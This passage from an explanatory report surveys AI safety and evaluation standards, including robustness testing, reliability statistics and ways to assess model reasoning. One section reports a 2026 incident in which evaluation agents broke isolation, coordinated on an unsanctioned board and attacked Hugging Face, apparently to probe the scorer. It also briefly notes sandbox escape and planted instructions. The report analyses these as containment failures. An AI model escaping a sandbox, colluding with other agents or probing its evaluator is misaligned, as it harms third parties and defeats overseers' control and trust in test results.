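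TR 5469's definitions also don't fit the agent well. It defines harm as physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A lost payment is a financial loss, which the definition doesn't list, and it is debatable whether a deleted file counts as damaged property. The report does mention that safety functions reduce the risk of serious economic consequences, but it mainly concerns equipment such as machinery and vehicles. A software company can borrow the report's architectures, but the classifications were not meant for work such as handling invoices.

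### P7009.1: intervening when behaviour is anomalous

The working group behind IEEE 7009 is developing an extension, IEEE project P7009.1, *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), which deals with how to intervene when a system behaves anomalously. It covers capabilities that help keep systems free from unacceptable risk of harm during operation. These capabilities are meant to form part of a safety management system, an organization's arrangements for assigning responsibility, reporting problems and learning from them.

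P7009.1 extends IEEE 7009, which covers the design of fail-safe mechanisms, to what happens after a system enters service. That is useful for agents, whose owners often change their tools, permissions and instructions after deployment. The drafters are also interested in sequences of events, and their search terms for the extension include "domino" and "chain of event". This is promising because an agent that builds on its own earlier mistake produces such a sequence.

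The main difficulty is deciding what counts as anomalous. For a robot, the operator can compare speed, position and motor current with known ranges. The payment agent's harmful step was an ordinary bank transfer, which a monitor for unusual behaviour could easily miss. A capable agent may also solve a problem in a new way without doing any harm. The scope does not specify whether "anomalous" means statistically unusual, contrary to instructions, or dangerous, and a monitor for one of these would miss many cases of the others.

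IEEE approved the P7009.1 project on 12 November 2024 and still listed it as active in January 2026. The catalogue entry for its parent standard, IEEE 7009, showed no active projects in June, but the entry is probably incomplete, because Farrell and colleagues cited P7009.1 as forthcoming that same month. If IEEE's usual four-year term applies, the authorization will run until the end of 2028.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

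From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were the likely attackers and took steps to contain them.

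METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

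Whether this was a malfunction depends on what counts as the system. The agents carried out a complicated operation without breaking down, and a test of technical ability alone might have scored it as a success. But the evaluation system as a whole had to keep the agents isolated, and it did not. If reliability means performing as required under given conditions, that system failed even if every component in the agents' software worked as its programmers intended.

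IEEE SA's 2017 request is broad enough for this reading because it refers to an "intended or unintended malfunction" and to compromised operations. The attack would also count as anomalous behaviour under almost any sensible reading of P7009.1. TR 5469 fits less well, because an intrusion into computers meets its definition of harm only if compromised data or services count as damaged property. But its concept of a systematic failure, which engineers can remove only by changing the design or procedures, describes the problem better than a random hardware fault would.

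The incident raises more concern about TR 5469's treatment of separation. TR 5469 gives a "sandbox", an isolated environment for running software, as an example of how to keep an AI component from affecting a safety function. At level D, even a Class III technology is acceptable because of that separation. A sandbox that reliably contains a faulty program may not contain agents that can find and exploit its weaknesses. Engineers who rely on level D for such agents should test the separation against deliberate escape attempts, and should not treat the agents' past good behaviour as a substitute for that test.

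Redundancy among the agents would not have helped much either. If joining the attack counts as a vote for it, about 58% voted in favor. An independent monitor that could cut the agents' outside connections would have been closer to what TR 5469 recommends, but it would have had to act during the three days of the attack. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its agents a week after it ended, when stopping them could only prevent another attack.

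## Testing narrow models for robustness and reliability

Engineers can design a monitor or a payment cap more easily when they know how often a model errs and what makes it err. Several documents describe how to find this out for narrow models. In a robustness test, engineers disturb the model's inputs and measure how much worse its answers get. In a reliability assessment, they use records of past failures to estimate how long the system will run before it fails again.

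| Document | Status | What the tester disturbs | How the tester measures the effect | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEE 3129-2023 | Standard, published 2 June 2023, active | Images | Indicators for corruptions and attacks | None in the public abstract |
| IEEE 3168-2024 | Standard, published 9 August 2024, active | Text | Robustness metrics with set calculations | None in the public abstract |
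| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Technical report, published 10 March 2021 | Inputs to neural networks | Overview of existing methods | None, as it gives background |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | International Standard, published 1 August 2023 | Inputs within a defined range | Proof, counterexample or no result | The user defines what to prove |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Final draft as of June 2026 | Inputs within or outside the intended use | Mainly performance drop, failure rate or probability of failure | The user must set and justify one |

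### Image and text services: IEEE 3129 and IEEE 3168

IEEE 3129 is the *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service*. According to IEEE (2023), it contains test specifications and indicators for common corruptions and adversarial attacks. A corruption is ordinary damage to an image, such as blur or noise. An adversarial attack is a change designed to make the model fail, and it may be too small for a person to notice.

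Corruptions and attacks need different measures. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a research paper, defines corruption robustness as average performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance. Its test set has 15 types of corruption, including fog and blur, at five levels of severity. If a classifier correctly labels 999 of 1,000 slightly altered versions of a photograph, its average accuracy is 99.9%. Its worst-case accuracy is zero, because an attacker who can try every version will use the one that fails. A good score on fog and blur is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack.

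The same working group wrote IEEE 3168, which covers "Robustness Evaluation Test Methods" for language-processing services based on machine learning. It addresses both accidental corruptions, in which characters or words are deleted, added or repeated, and attacks, which may alter characters, words or whole sentences. IEEE intends the method for developers, providers and users, who can apply it during testing or validation, or after deployment. In September 2024, IEEE (2024) issued a correction sheet that only adds the names of 15 contributors.

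Neither public abstract mentions a pass mark. The AI Standards Hub, a British catalogue, may mislead buyers because its scope for IEEE 3129 (2023) includes the phrase "specifies robustness requirements", which the published standard's abstract does not. A supplier who claims to have tested a product under IEEE 3129 may have measured its robustness without meeting any particular level, so buyers should ask for the scores and the settings of each test.

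The group took about 19 months from project approval to publication for IEEE 3129 and 27 months for IEEE 3168. IEEE 7009 took seven years. IEEE's process can evidently be fairly quick when the subject is narrow.

### What local robustness means

The ISO/IEC 24029 series, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, applies to neural networks in general. Part 1 groups the available methods as statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2 covers formal methods, and Part 3 covers statistical ones.

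Much of this work uses local robustness. A classifier *f* is robust at an input *x*, within distance ε, if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ no further than ε from *x*. In an example from ISO/IEC (2023), a network correctly labels a photograph "car", and the property to check is that it gives the same label after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. The distance here is the angle of rotation.

A classifier that labels every photograph "car" satisfies this definition, so the definition is useful only for inputs where the tester knows the original label is right.

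The guarantee also covers only one photograph and its near variants. A global property would hold for every possible input, but the formula above cannot simply be extended to all images. If one image can change gradually into another, a classifier with at least two labels must switch labels somewhere, and it is not robust at that boundary. ISO/IEC suggest global properties for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where inputs like speed and altitude, unlike single pixels, have a physical meaning and valid ranges that engineers can define.

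### Statistical testing

In statistical testing, the tester samples altered inputs and counts the failures. The draft of Part 3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes several ways to score the result.

The simplest measure of robustness is the drop in performance between normal and disturbed conditions. A classifier that is 95% accurate on clear images and 88% accurate in fog has a drop of seven percentage points. Many answers can change even when the drop is small. If blur turns 60 correct answers out of 1,000 into wrong ones and 40 wrong answers into correct ones, accuracy falls by only two points, although at least 100 answers have changed. Detecting these changes requires comparing the classifier's answers on each image and its own blurred version, rather than on two separate collections of images.

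Testers can also write targeted tests and report the percentage that fail. For a text classifier, they might swap neighbouring characters to imitate typos, or add a random web address to a social media post, and check that the label stays the same. In other tests, the output should change. Adding a positive phrase to a review, for example, should raise the model's confidence that the review is positive, or at least not lower it by more than a set amount.

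A more demanding approach estimates the probability that a random disturbance breaks the required property. Simple sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, so statisticians use simulations that concentrate on regions where failures are more likely. The draft also includes methods based on how well separated a model's data are, or how curved its outputs are. ISO/IEC recommend these methods only for comparing models, because they do not give an absolute measure of robustness.

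Another method in the draft uses low uncertainty in a model's predictions as a sign of robustness. That seems a weak sign by itself, given the warning in TR 5469 that classifiers often give confident wrong answers.

ISO/IEC set no numerical thresholds for performance drops, failure rates or probabilities of violation. They require users to choose a threshold before the assessment, based on the task and existing good practice, and to justify it in the documentation. The classifier in the fog example would therefore count as robust with a threshold of ten points but not with a threshold of five. Leaving the choice to users is reasonable for a standard that covers everything from heart monitors to speech recognition, but the word "robust" in a supplier's report has little meaning without the threshold.

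Users must also define the domain, meaning the range of inputs they intend the system to handle. ISO/IEC give the example of a speech recognition system for the German spoken in Germany. Background noise is a disturbance within the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Testing on Austrian speakers doesn't imply that the system was meant for them, but the results help potential users in Vienna know what to expect.

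The main burden of statistical testing is the data it requires. The samples have to represent the domain, someone often has to label them, and even a large sample can miss a rare failure. ISO/IEC also require testers to cover meaningful combinations of disturbances, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly, with ten types of disturbance giving 45 pairs.

Part 3 is close to publication. The vote on the enquiry draft closed on 28 April 2026, and by June ISO/IEC had registered the text for formal approval.

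### Formal proof

Formal methods can show that no altered input within a chosen range changes a network's answer. Engineers write the network as a mathematical function, state the required property, then use software to check whether the network has that property. The check ends with a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

Trying every input is rarely practical. In Part 2, for example, ISO/IEC ask whether changing any one pixel can change the label "car". A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels has about 168 billion one-pixel variants, and testing them all at 10,000 images per second would take more than six months. Changing two pixels gives about 10²² variants.

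A technique called abstract interpretation avoids this by calculating a range for each label that is certain to contain every possible score. If the score for "car" stays between 3 and 5 while the score for "airplane" stays between 1 and 2, the label cannot change. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the calculation may have overestimated how much the scores vary.

Solvers can be more exact, but they may take too long. In a common type of network, each internal unit is either active or inactive for a given input, so fifty units have up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) combinations. A good solver rules out most of these without checking each one, but the worst-case solving time still grows exponentially with the number of units. ISO/IEC acknowledge that formal methods have problems of scale but consider them applicable to all types of neural networks.

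A robustness proof covers only the specified disturbance. For example, proving that a network is robust to rotation doesn't show that it is robust to fog. The proof may also stop applying when the developer moves the network to cheaper hardware that rounds numbers differently, so ISO/IEC recommend checking robustness again after such a change.

### Expert judgement

The empirical methods in Part 1 include field trials, where specialists watch a system in realistic conditions and decide whether it behaves acceptably. Experts can also examine which parts of an input influenced an output, a property ISO/IEC call relevance. For example, an expert might find that a network recognizes ships by the water around them. Such a network could label every test image correctly but would probably fail on a ship in dry dock.

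Relevance analysis comes closest of the methods in the series to checking a model's reasoning, because it examines why the model gave an answer. But it does not establish that the local robustness formula holds, since nobody can inspect every nearby input. It also requires a specialist's time for each case. The draft of Part 3 warns that these interpretations are subjective, apply to one input at a time, and can amplify the expert's bias when someone generalizes from them.

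A sensible order for testing a safety-critical classifier would be to find weak spots with quick statistical tests, then try to prove the few properties that matter most, and reserve expert review for cases where the classifier may have used the wrong feature to reach the right answer.

### TS 25570 and the time between failures

TS 25570, ISO/IEC's planned specification on reliability assessment, is intended for estimating how long a system will work in practice, which none of these tests does. It continues a preliminary item, PWI 42118. ISO/IEC's *Outline for Form 4*, which the working group circulated under that number in August 2024, has the same title and scope as the formal proposal of October 2024 and nearly the same text. ISO/IEC still had only a working draft in July 2026, so the details below are plans.

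The proposal's main argument is that testing, which compares outputs with expected outputs, differs from reliability assessment, which forecasts failure-free operation over a period. ISO/IEC argue that people need such forecasts before they deploy AI in surgery, vehicles or elderly care, where a failure may cause injury. They say that ordinary software has well-established reliability measures but AI does not, and they cite policy documents from nine jurisdictions that call for reliable AI.

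The proposed metrics come partly from an existing software standard and include the failure rate and the mean time between failures. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of running for time *t* without a failure is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the mean time between failures. A system that fails on average every 500 hours has a 95% chance of running for a day without a failure and a 24% chance of running for 30 days.

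Failure rates are seldom constant, because developers repair faults and conditions change. Engineers therefore log failures, choose a statistical model that fits them, estimate its parameters and calculate the reliability. The models in the *Outline for Form 4* include two named after the software engineer John Musa. Each repair lowers the failure rate by a fixed amount in Musa's basic model and by a fixed proportion in the Musa-Okumoto model, where early repairs therefore help the most.

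The choice of model matters, and the best one may differ between systems. The outline cites research by Jie Min and colleagues on self-driving cars, where one type of curve suited Waymo and Cruise, another suited Pony AI and a third suited Zoox. The failures were "disengagements", when the car's system gave a warning or the test driver had to take over. A cautious driver takes over more often, so the data partly reflect how cautious the drivers were.

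One example in the outline is a rule engine in a banking product. After extensive testing, it had only a 10⁻⁸ probability of running for one hour without a failure, which at a constant rate would mean a failure about every three minutes. The developers set a target of an 85% chance of running for 24 hours, and the statistical model predicted that they had 45 more faults to find, which they reportedly found and fixed. The outline gives no source or data for this case, so the case illustrates the method but is poor evidence that it works.

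ISO/IEC exclude factual correctness from the assessment, which is in some tension with one of their sample cases, where an AI agent that proposes overlapping meetings has a reliability failure. The assessor will have to decide which errors count as failures. If false answers don't count, a chatbot that never crashes could score very well while giving them.

### The 299-trial calculation

A textbook calculation, which is not part of the ISO/IEC proposal, shows how much testing a reliability claim needs. If a system succeeds with probability 0.99 on each independent trial, its chance of succeeding *n* times in a row is 0.99ⁿ. To claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that a system with exactly 99% reliability would have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all:

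0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The tester therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 trials in total. Each additional nine in the claimed reliability requires about ten times as many trials, and 99.99% reliability needs 29,956 trials without a failure.

Good systems can easily fail this test. A system that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance. A supplier may be tempted to repeat the test and report only the best attempt. With three attempts, a system with 99% reliability has about a 14% chance of passing instead of 5%, so buyers should ask how many attempts the supplier made.

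### Which assumptions fail for agents

The calculation assumes that the trials come from the same distribution of inputs that the system will face in use. This assumption can fail even for a narrow model. Suppose a speech recognizer is right on 90% of men's recordings and 96% of women's. Its accuracy is 93% when half the speakers are men, but 91.2% when 80% are men. For an agent, the distribution shifts during the task, because each action affects what the agent sees next. Websites and tools also change, and an attacker can put instructions in a document that the agent will read.

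The second problem is that trials may not be independent, since even separate runs may share a memory, a faulty tool or the same misreading of an instruction. Suppose 299 trials consist of 13 groups of 23 similar tasks, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. By a standard approximation, they provide only as much information as about 25 independent trials. If all 299 succeed, they support a claim of 89% reliability, rather than the 99% that 299 independent successes would support.

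ISO/IEC recognize part of this difficulty. In the 24029 series, "reachability" means whether an AI agent can end up in a particular set of states, such as a collision. According to the draft of Part 3, stability tests treat each input as independent, whereas reachability tests need coherent sequences of actions. ISO/IEC advise using statistical methods to test reachability only when the output space is small enough. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a language-model agent that writes its own commands has far more.

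Local robustness also assumes one correct output for inputs near *x*. An agent booking a trip from Paris to Rome could choose any of several suitable flights. If a typing error in the request leads it to choose a different flight at the same price, a stability test would record a failure that the traveller doesn't care about. The agent could also pass the test by booking the same wrong flight every time.

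For agents, the distance ε is perhaps the weakest part of the definition. A small change in pixel values usually doesn't change a picture's meaning, but an extra zero on an invoice multiplies the payment by ten. Changing "remove these files" to "delete these files" may not alter the meaning, while removing "not" from an instruction can reverse it. Text classifiers already have this problem. If a tester working with IEEE 3168 randomly deletes a word and this changes the meaning, the classifier should change its answer.

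Measuring distance by meaning would be better, but it requires another model or a person to judge what two sentences mean. The robustness result then depends on how reliable that judge is.

### Agents in fixed settings

Many agents have limited jobs, and a company can still test those by sampling. The meeting scheduler in ISO/IEC's outline is a good candidate. It reads a user's email and calendar, then proposes times and places for client meetings. The outline suggests collecting the cases where it fails, fitting a reliability model, and checking the estimated improvement first on past data and then in production.

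The 299-trial test could also work here. The company would fix the model version and the tools, draw requests at random from its records, and restore the calendar after each run. Repeating one request 299 times would measure only how consistently the agent handles that request. A program would check whether the agent had invited the right people and avoided overlaps. Each complete run counts as one trial, so the steps within a run don't have to be independent. More than one meeting time can pass, and the tester doesn't need to measure the distance between requests. At ten minutes per run, the test would take about 50 hours.

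This reply is convincing for the scheduler, but it supports only a narrow claim. At 99% reliability, a company that arranges 500 meetings a week should still expect about five failures a week, and a double booking counts the same as a confidential email sent to the wrong client. A random sample of old requests would also probably miss malicious invitations, which need a separate adversarial test.

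The result is also no longer valid once the system changes. A sample case in ISO/IEC's August 2024 outline describes a product that automatically uses the latest version of a language model, and some updates stop it from producing output in the required form. A scheduler whose supplier updates the model every month would need another 299 runs each time to support the same claim.

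## Evaluating language models: right answers and sound reasoning

The 299-run test of a meeting scheduler counts a run as a success if the invitations are right, even if the model made a lucky guess instead of working out everyone's time zones. IEEE has published two documents on evaluating such models, IEEE 3128-2025 and IEEE 3378-2025, and has three related projects, P3419, P3426 and P3953. Judging by their public texts, all five are about what a system produces or how it behaves, and none clearly requires anyone to check the steps behind an answer.

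| Document | Subject | Status | Free text | What evaluators look at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IEEE 3128-2025 | Dialogue systems | Recommended practice, published 28 March 2025, active | Abstract and scope | Behaviour and performance |
| IEEE 3378-2025 | Large-scale deep learning models | Standard, released 27 January 2026, active | Abstract | Tasks and metrics, without details |
| P3419 | Large language models | Project approved 21 September 2023, active in January 2026 | Scope | Capabilities, through tasks and metrics |
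| P3426 | Foundation models | Project approved 6 December 2023, active in July 2026 | Scope | Perception, cognition and learning |
| P3953 | Conversational applications | Project approved 12 February 2026, active in June 2026 | Scope | Consistent and predictable behaviour |

### What the IEEE documents check

IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Dialogue System Capabilities* (2025) divides the abilities of chatbots and similar systems into cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence and system completeness. Evaluators use a checklist to place a system at one of five levels, L1 to L5, in each category. In the project's scope, IEEE based the levels on an "analysis of behavior and performance". Evaluators can observe both from outside, so a chatbot could presumably reach a high cognitive level by giving good answers even if its reasoning was bad.

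The checklists are in the paid text and may include an item on explaining answers, but such an item would not show that the chatbot used the explanation to reach the answer. None of the keywords IEEE lists for the 34-page document refers to reasoning or inference.

IEEE's *Standard for Framework and Process for Large-Scale Deep Learning Model Evaluation* (2026) is broader. Its 48 pages cover a reference architecture; requirements for software, hardware and performance; the tasks that large models can support; and metrics for evaluating them. The abstract doesn't list the metrics. Given this scope, reasoning is probably one task among many, if the standard covers it at all.

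P3419, IEEE's *Standard for Large Language Model Evaluation*, will use a framework of "capability-task-metrics". An evaluator might choose arithmetic reasoning as the capability, word problems as the task, and the share of correct answers as the metric. To check the reasoning, the evaluator could instead measure the share of solutions in which every step is valid. The scope does not specify whether evaluations should do this, but it mentions "objective and subjective viewpoints", which might allow human judges to read the solutions.

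P3426, IEEE's *Standard for Defining and Measuring the Capabilities of AI Foundation Models*, is inspired by IQ tests. Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many uses. In a typical IQ test, the examiner scores only the answer, which is risky with AI models because they may reach it in a way no person would. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from July 2026, describes research at the Santa Fe Institute in which models did very well on visual analogy puzzles by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". IQ tests contain similar puzzles, so P3426 would need items on which the shortcuts fail.

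P3953, IEEE's *Standard for Safety, Reliability, and Explainable Deployment of User-Facing Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, covers applications rather than models. Its scope describes reliability as consistent and predictable behaviour, as intended and within the application's bounds. A bank's chatbot that gives every customer the same wrong interest rate behaves consistently and predictably, so this error violates the standard only if "as intended" includes being correct. The title also mentions explainability, but the scope describes only safety and reliability measures.

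If IEEE's usual four-year term applies, the authorizations for P3419 and P3426 run until the end of 2027 and the one for P3953 until the end of 2030. The drafters therefore still have time to add requirements on reasoning.

### IEEE 1232: a reasoner that engineers could inspect

An older standard, IEEE 1232, *Standard for Artificial Intelligence Exchange and Service Tie to All Test Environments* (2011), dealt with reasoning much more directly. It defined the interfaces and knowledge-exchange format for programs that diagnose faults in electronic equipment.

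IEC's *Artificial Intelligence Exchange and Service Tie to All Test Environments (AI-ESTATE)* (2012), the international edition of the same text, sets out that knowledge explicitly in "information models", which list objects, the relationships between them and the constraints on both. The models include fault trees, Bayesian networks (which connect causes and symptoms by probabilities) and the D-matrix, a table showing which tests detect which faults.

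For example, test 1 might detect a fault in either the power supply or the amplifier, while test 2 detects only a fault in the amplifier. If test 1 fails and test 2 passes, the program concludes that the power supply is faulty, assuming the only fault is in one of those two parts. A technician who doubts the diagnosis can read the table and may discover that test 2 often misses amplifier faults, but nobody can read the billions of parameters in a language model this way.

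The standard made reasoning easy to inspect but did not guarantee that it was correct, since a program could use the right format and still contain a wrong entry in its table. The text includes a notice that it is "not intended to ensure safety".

IEEE 1232 became inactive on 25 March 2021, exactly ten years after its publication, although IEC still lists its own edition as published. In November 2024, IEEE approved a project to revise it as the *Standard for System Diagnostic Data and Services*. The new title omits "artificial intelligence", but the scope still includes diagnostic reasoning.

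### Two studies of flawed reasoning

Flawed reasoning is a danger even when a model's answers are right, because it can inflate a test score. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 test questions right, 20 of them by a shortcut that works only half the time on new questions. Its accuracy would fall to about 85% in use. In December 2025, IEEE's magazine, Spectrum, covered two studies of faulty reasoning, one on medical systems and one on beliefs.

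In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several language-model agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. They ran six such systems on six sets of medical questions, three with text only and three with images, using four models for each type, for a total of 144 combinations and 14,400 cases. They identified ten kinds of failure from 720 logs, then used an automated auditor to look for them at fixed points in each discussion. These figures are from the revised version of the paper.

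In 16.63% of cases, an agent stated an observation that the text or image did not support. In 28.76%, the final synthesis accepted a claim because of the agent's role, such as "radiologist", without a check of the evidence. In 5.11%, a correct minority view was overruled by a wrong majority.

In one case, an agent looking at a pathology image chose the correct option, A, but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents then reasoned as if the image showed surgery, and the group unanimously chose B, which was wrong. A test that scored only the first agent's answer would have missed its error in reading the image.

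The auditor's results need some correction. Medical experts reviewed 400 of its verdicts, half of which reported a failure. They rejected 48 of the 200 reported failures, about a quarter, and found six failures among the 200 cases it had cleared. Even this low miss rate matters when failures are rare. If the auditor flags 5% of all cases and the same error rates apply, it correctly identifies failures in 3.8% of all cases and misses them in almost another 3%.

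Some of the failures are also more serious than others. Agents repeated their initial views in 98.42% of cases, which is worrying if they didn't recheck the evidence, but repeating a correct view may do no harm. Because nearly every case fails this criterion, it is also of little use for comparing systems. The rates include cases with both right and wrong final answers, so they don't show how often agents reached a correct diagnosis through flawed reasoning.

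According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models to test whether they can separate what a person believes from what is true. Newer models judged true and false statements correctly about 91% of the time. But when a user wrote "I believe that…", these models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge the belief if it was false than if it was true, and tended to correct the user instead. This would be a serious fault in software for psychiatrists, who need an accurate record of a patient's false beliefs.

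The accuracy of newer models fell by only 1.6% when false beliefs were attributed to someone else ("Mary believes that…"). The models can evidently handle false beliefs in some settings, so the problem seems to be how they interpret the question.

Nguyen and Salim (2026) support that reading in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*. They tested ten open-weight models on 1,000 statements, half true and half false, using 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models answered questions such as "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", and the right answer was always yes. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower on false statements than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher on false statements.

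Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7% for the verbs "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", while telling them to check the facts lowered it to 37.2%. The models therefore had most of the ability they seemed to lack, but they often answered whether the statement was true instead of whether the user believed it. The experiment used one benchmark and single-turn conversations, and it did not include the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

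Both studies of belief found the flaw by scoring answers. This supports the other side of the dispute, because a well-designed set of questions can expose bad reasoning without anyone inspecting the steps.

### The case for ranking outcomes above process

The other side has support within IEEE. Project P3396, *Recommended Practice for Defining and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk, Safety, Trustworthiness*, dates from 21 September 2023. The AI Standards Hub listed it as "pre-draft" in June 2025, and only its scope is public. The scope describes a "principles-based framework" covering AI's role in generating information and making decisions, but does not rank outcomes above process.

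That argument comes from Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025), in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*. Tong chairs IEEE's AI Standards Committee, and the paper presents its approach as the working group's. Like the P3395 white paper, it states that it is not an IEEE standard.

Tong and colleagues distinguish process risk, which comes from how people build and operate a system, from outcome risk, which comes from what the system produces or does. Biased training data and too little testing are examples of process risk. A completely transparent model can still produce harmful content, and a badly built one may produce only benign outputs. On this view, a flaw in the process matters mainly because of the harm it may cause, so evaluators should start with the harm.

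They then sort outputs into four types:

- perception-level information, such as a deepfake video;
- knowledge-level information, such as an answer to a factual question;
- decisions and action plans, such as advice to take a medicine;
- control tokens, such as passwords or commands that a computer will execute.

Each type has its own typical harms and division of responsibility. For a diagnostic tool, the hospital has to make sure that the tool is clinically validated and that doctors understand its limits, while the developer has to build in safeguards such as flagging uncertainty. The paper presents this approach as more precise than labelling whole sectors, such as education, as high-risk.

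This is a reasonable way to set priorities, and it conflicts with the medical audit less than it first appears to, because "process" in the paper means development and oversight, not the steps of an argument. If a doctor reads a summary of the agents' discussion, a false observation in that summary is knowledge-level information, and the harm it does is an outcome. Under Tong and colleagues' scheme, someone should therefore check the observation. Reasoning that nobody reads matters only if it predicts how the system will behave later.

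The worst outcomes are also hard to measure when they are rare. Extending the 299-trial test to fatal errors that occur once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 cases, and nobody wants to run that many trials on patients. Evidence of bad reasoning could give a much earlier warning if it predicts errors. Tong and colleagues accept that process can predict harm and list process risk factors for every type of output.

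In this dispute, much depends on whether someone can verify an answer before acting on it. Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, points out in the Quanta Magazine essay that the predictions of AlphaFold, Google's AI tool for predicting protein structures, seem to work even though nobody knows what associations it relies on. Biologists can test those predictions in a laboratory. Mitchell still wants "the right answer for the right reason" from reasoning models, so that people can trust them in fields where answers are harder to verify. An emergency doctor may have to act on a diagnosis before anyone can confirm it, so the case for examining a model's reasoning steps is stronger in emergency medicine than in programming, where developers can run the code.

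### Why reasoning steps are hard to standardize

Evaluators can have a model write out its reasoning and then grade each step, though the written steps may not be what produced the answer. Many recent models already write such a "chain of thought" before they answer.

Quanta Magazine describes several experiments on how models' written reasoning relates to their answers. In 2025, Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning texts with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. A model trained only on correct texts still sometimes wrote invalid steps and then gave the right solution. Researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics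 questions. A standard that required every written step to be valid would penalize some models for invalid text that did not affect their answers, and would pass others that did not use the valid text they wrote.

These results may not apply to the strongest models. The researchers interviewed for the essay accepted that findings from small open models do not always generalize. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed an earlier critique by Apple researchers as the result of a training quirk that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have. He also pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI released for a mathematical proof in 2026, but this was a "rewritten summary". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning, so outsiders can't determine whether the results apply to those models. A standard on reasoning steps would first have to give assessors access to those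 steps.

Written reasoning does contain some useful evidence. Nguyen and Salim used another language model to sort a sample of the reasoning texts by strategy. Accuracy on false statements was 25.1% for texts that used fact-checking, compared with 75.8% for all other strategies. An assessor could therefore use the text to find likely errors, even if the text did not cause them. Looking inside the models worked less well. When the researchers directly reduced the models' attention to the claim, accuracy on false statements rose from 59% to 71% in one model, but the other nine showed small, mixed or no effects.

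Valid solutions can also use different approaches. In the same experiment, 57.1% of the sampled responses did not mainly check facts. Some argued that stating a belief implies holding it, some repeated the user's words, and some gave no reasoning. As a group, these responses were about as accurate on false statements as on true ones. The question "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" hardly needs an argument, so a checklist that required one would penalize a model that answered from the wording alone.

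A mathematics problem can also be solved correctly in different ways. One student may add the numbers from 1 to 100 by making 50 pairs that each sum to 101, while another adds them one at a time. Both get 5,050, but their working has almost nothing in common, so marking one against the other would be pointless. Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, accepts any valid proof because it tests whether each step follows from what came before. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean, but no comparable program can check a doctor's reading of a scan.

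Assessors can't accept every difference in reasoning, though. In one case from the audit by Zhu and colleagues, three agents all chose option E but used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that wrote the conclusion treated this as a difference in terminology. An assessor needs enough medical knowledge to tell whether two different arguments are both valid or contradict each other.

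### What a testable requirement could look like

A standard could avoid most of these problems by testing how answers change when the question changes. For a language model, a clause might read: "The supplier shall test at least 400 questions, each in five wordings with the same correct answer. Accuracy on the worst wording shall be no more than five percentage points below accuracy on the best." The numbers are illustrative. If two wordings give different results on 10% of 400 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about three points, so a limit of five allows for some chance variation.

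The models that Nguyen and Salim tested would fail by a wide margin on false statements. Their average accuracy was 33.4% with the phrasing "vaguely remember" and 69.1% with "seriously doubt". Even with the instruction not to check facts, their averages ranged from 62.0% to 81.5%, depending on the phrasing.

A model that always says yes would pass this clause if every correct answer were yes. The test should therefore also include questions such as "Is it true that X?", which Nguyen and Salim used as a control. These would also help detect whether a supplier had improved the score by stopping the model from correcting false statements when users need it to. The evaluator should keep the wording of the questions secret so that developers can't train the model on them.

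A second clause could require a test of whether an answer depends on the right evidence. For example, a model's medical advice should change if an evaluator changes the patient's potassium level from normal to dangerously high, but not if the evaluator changes the patient's name. This test requires no access to the model's reasoning and allows any valid way of reaching the answer. It can miss a shortcut that happens to produce the right responses to the chosen changes, so the evaluator would need many kinds of change, designed by people who know the field.

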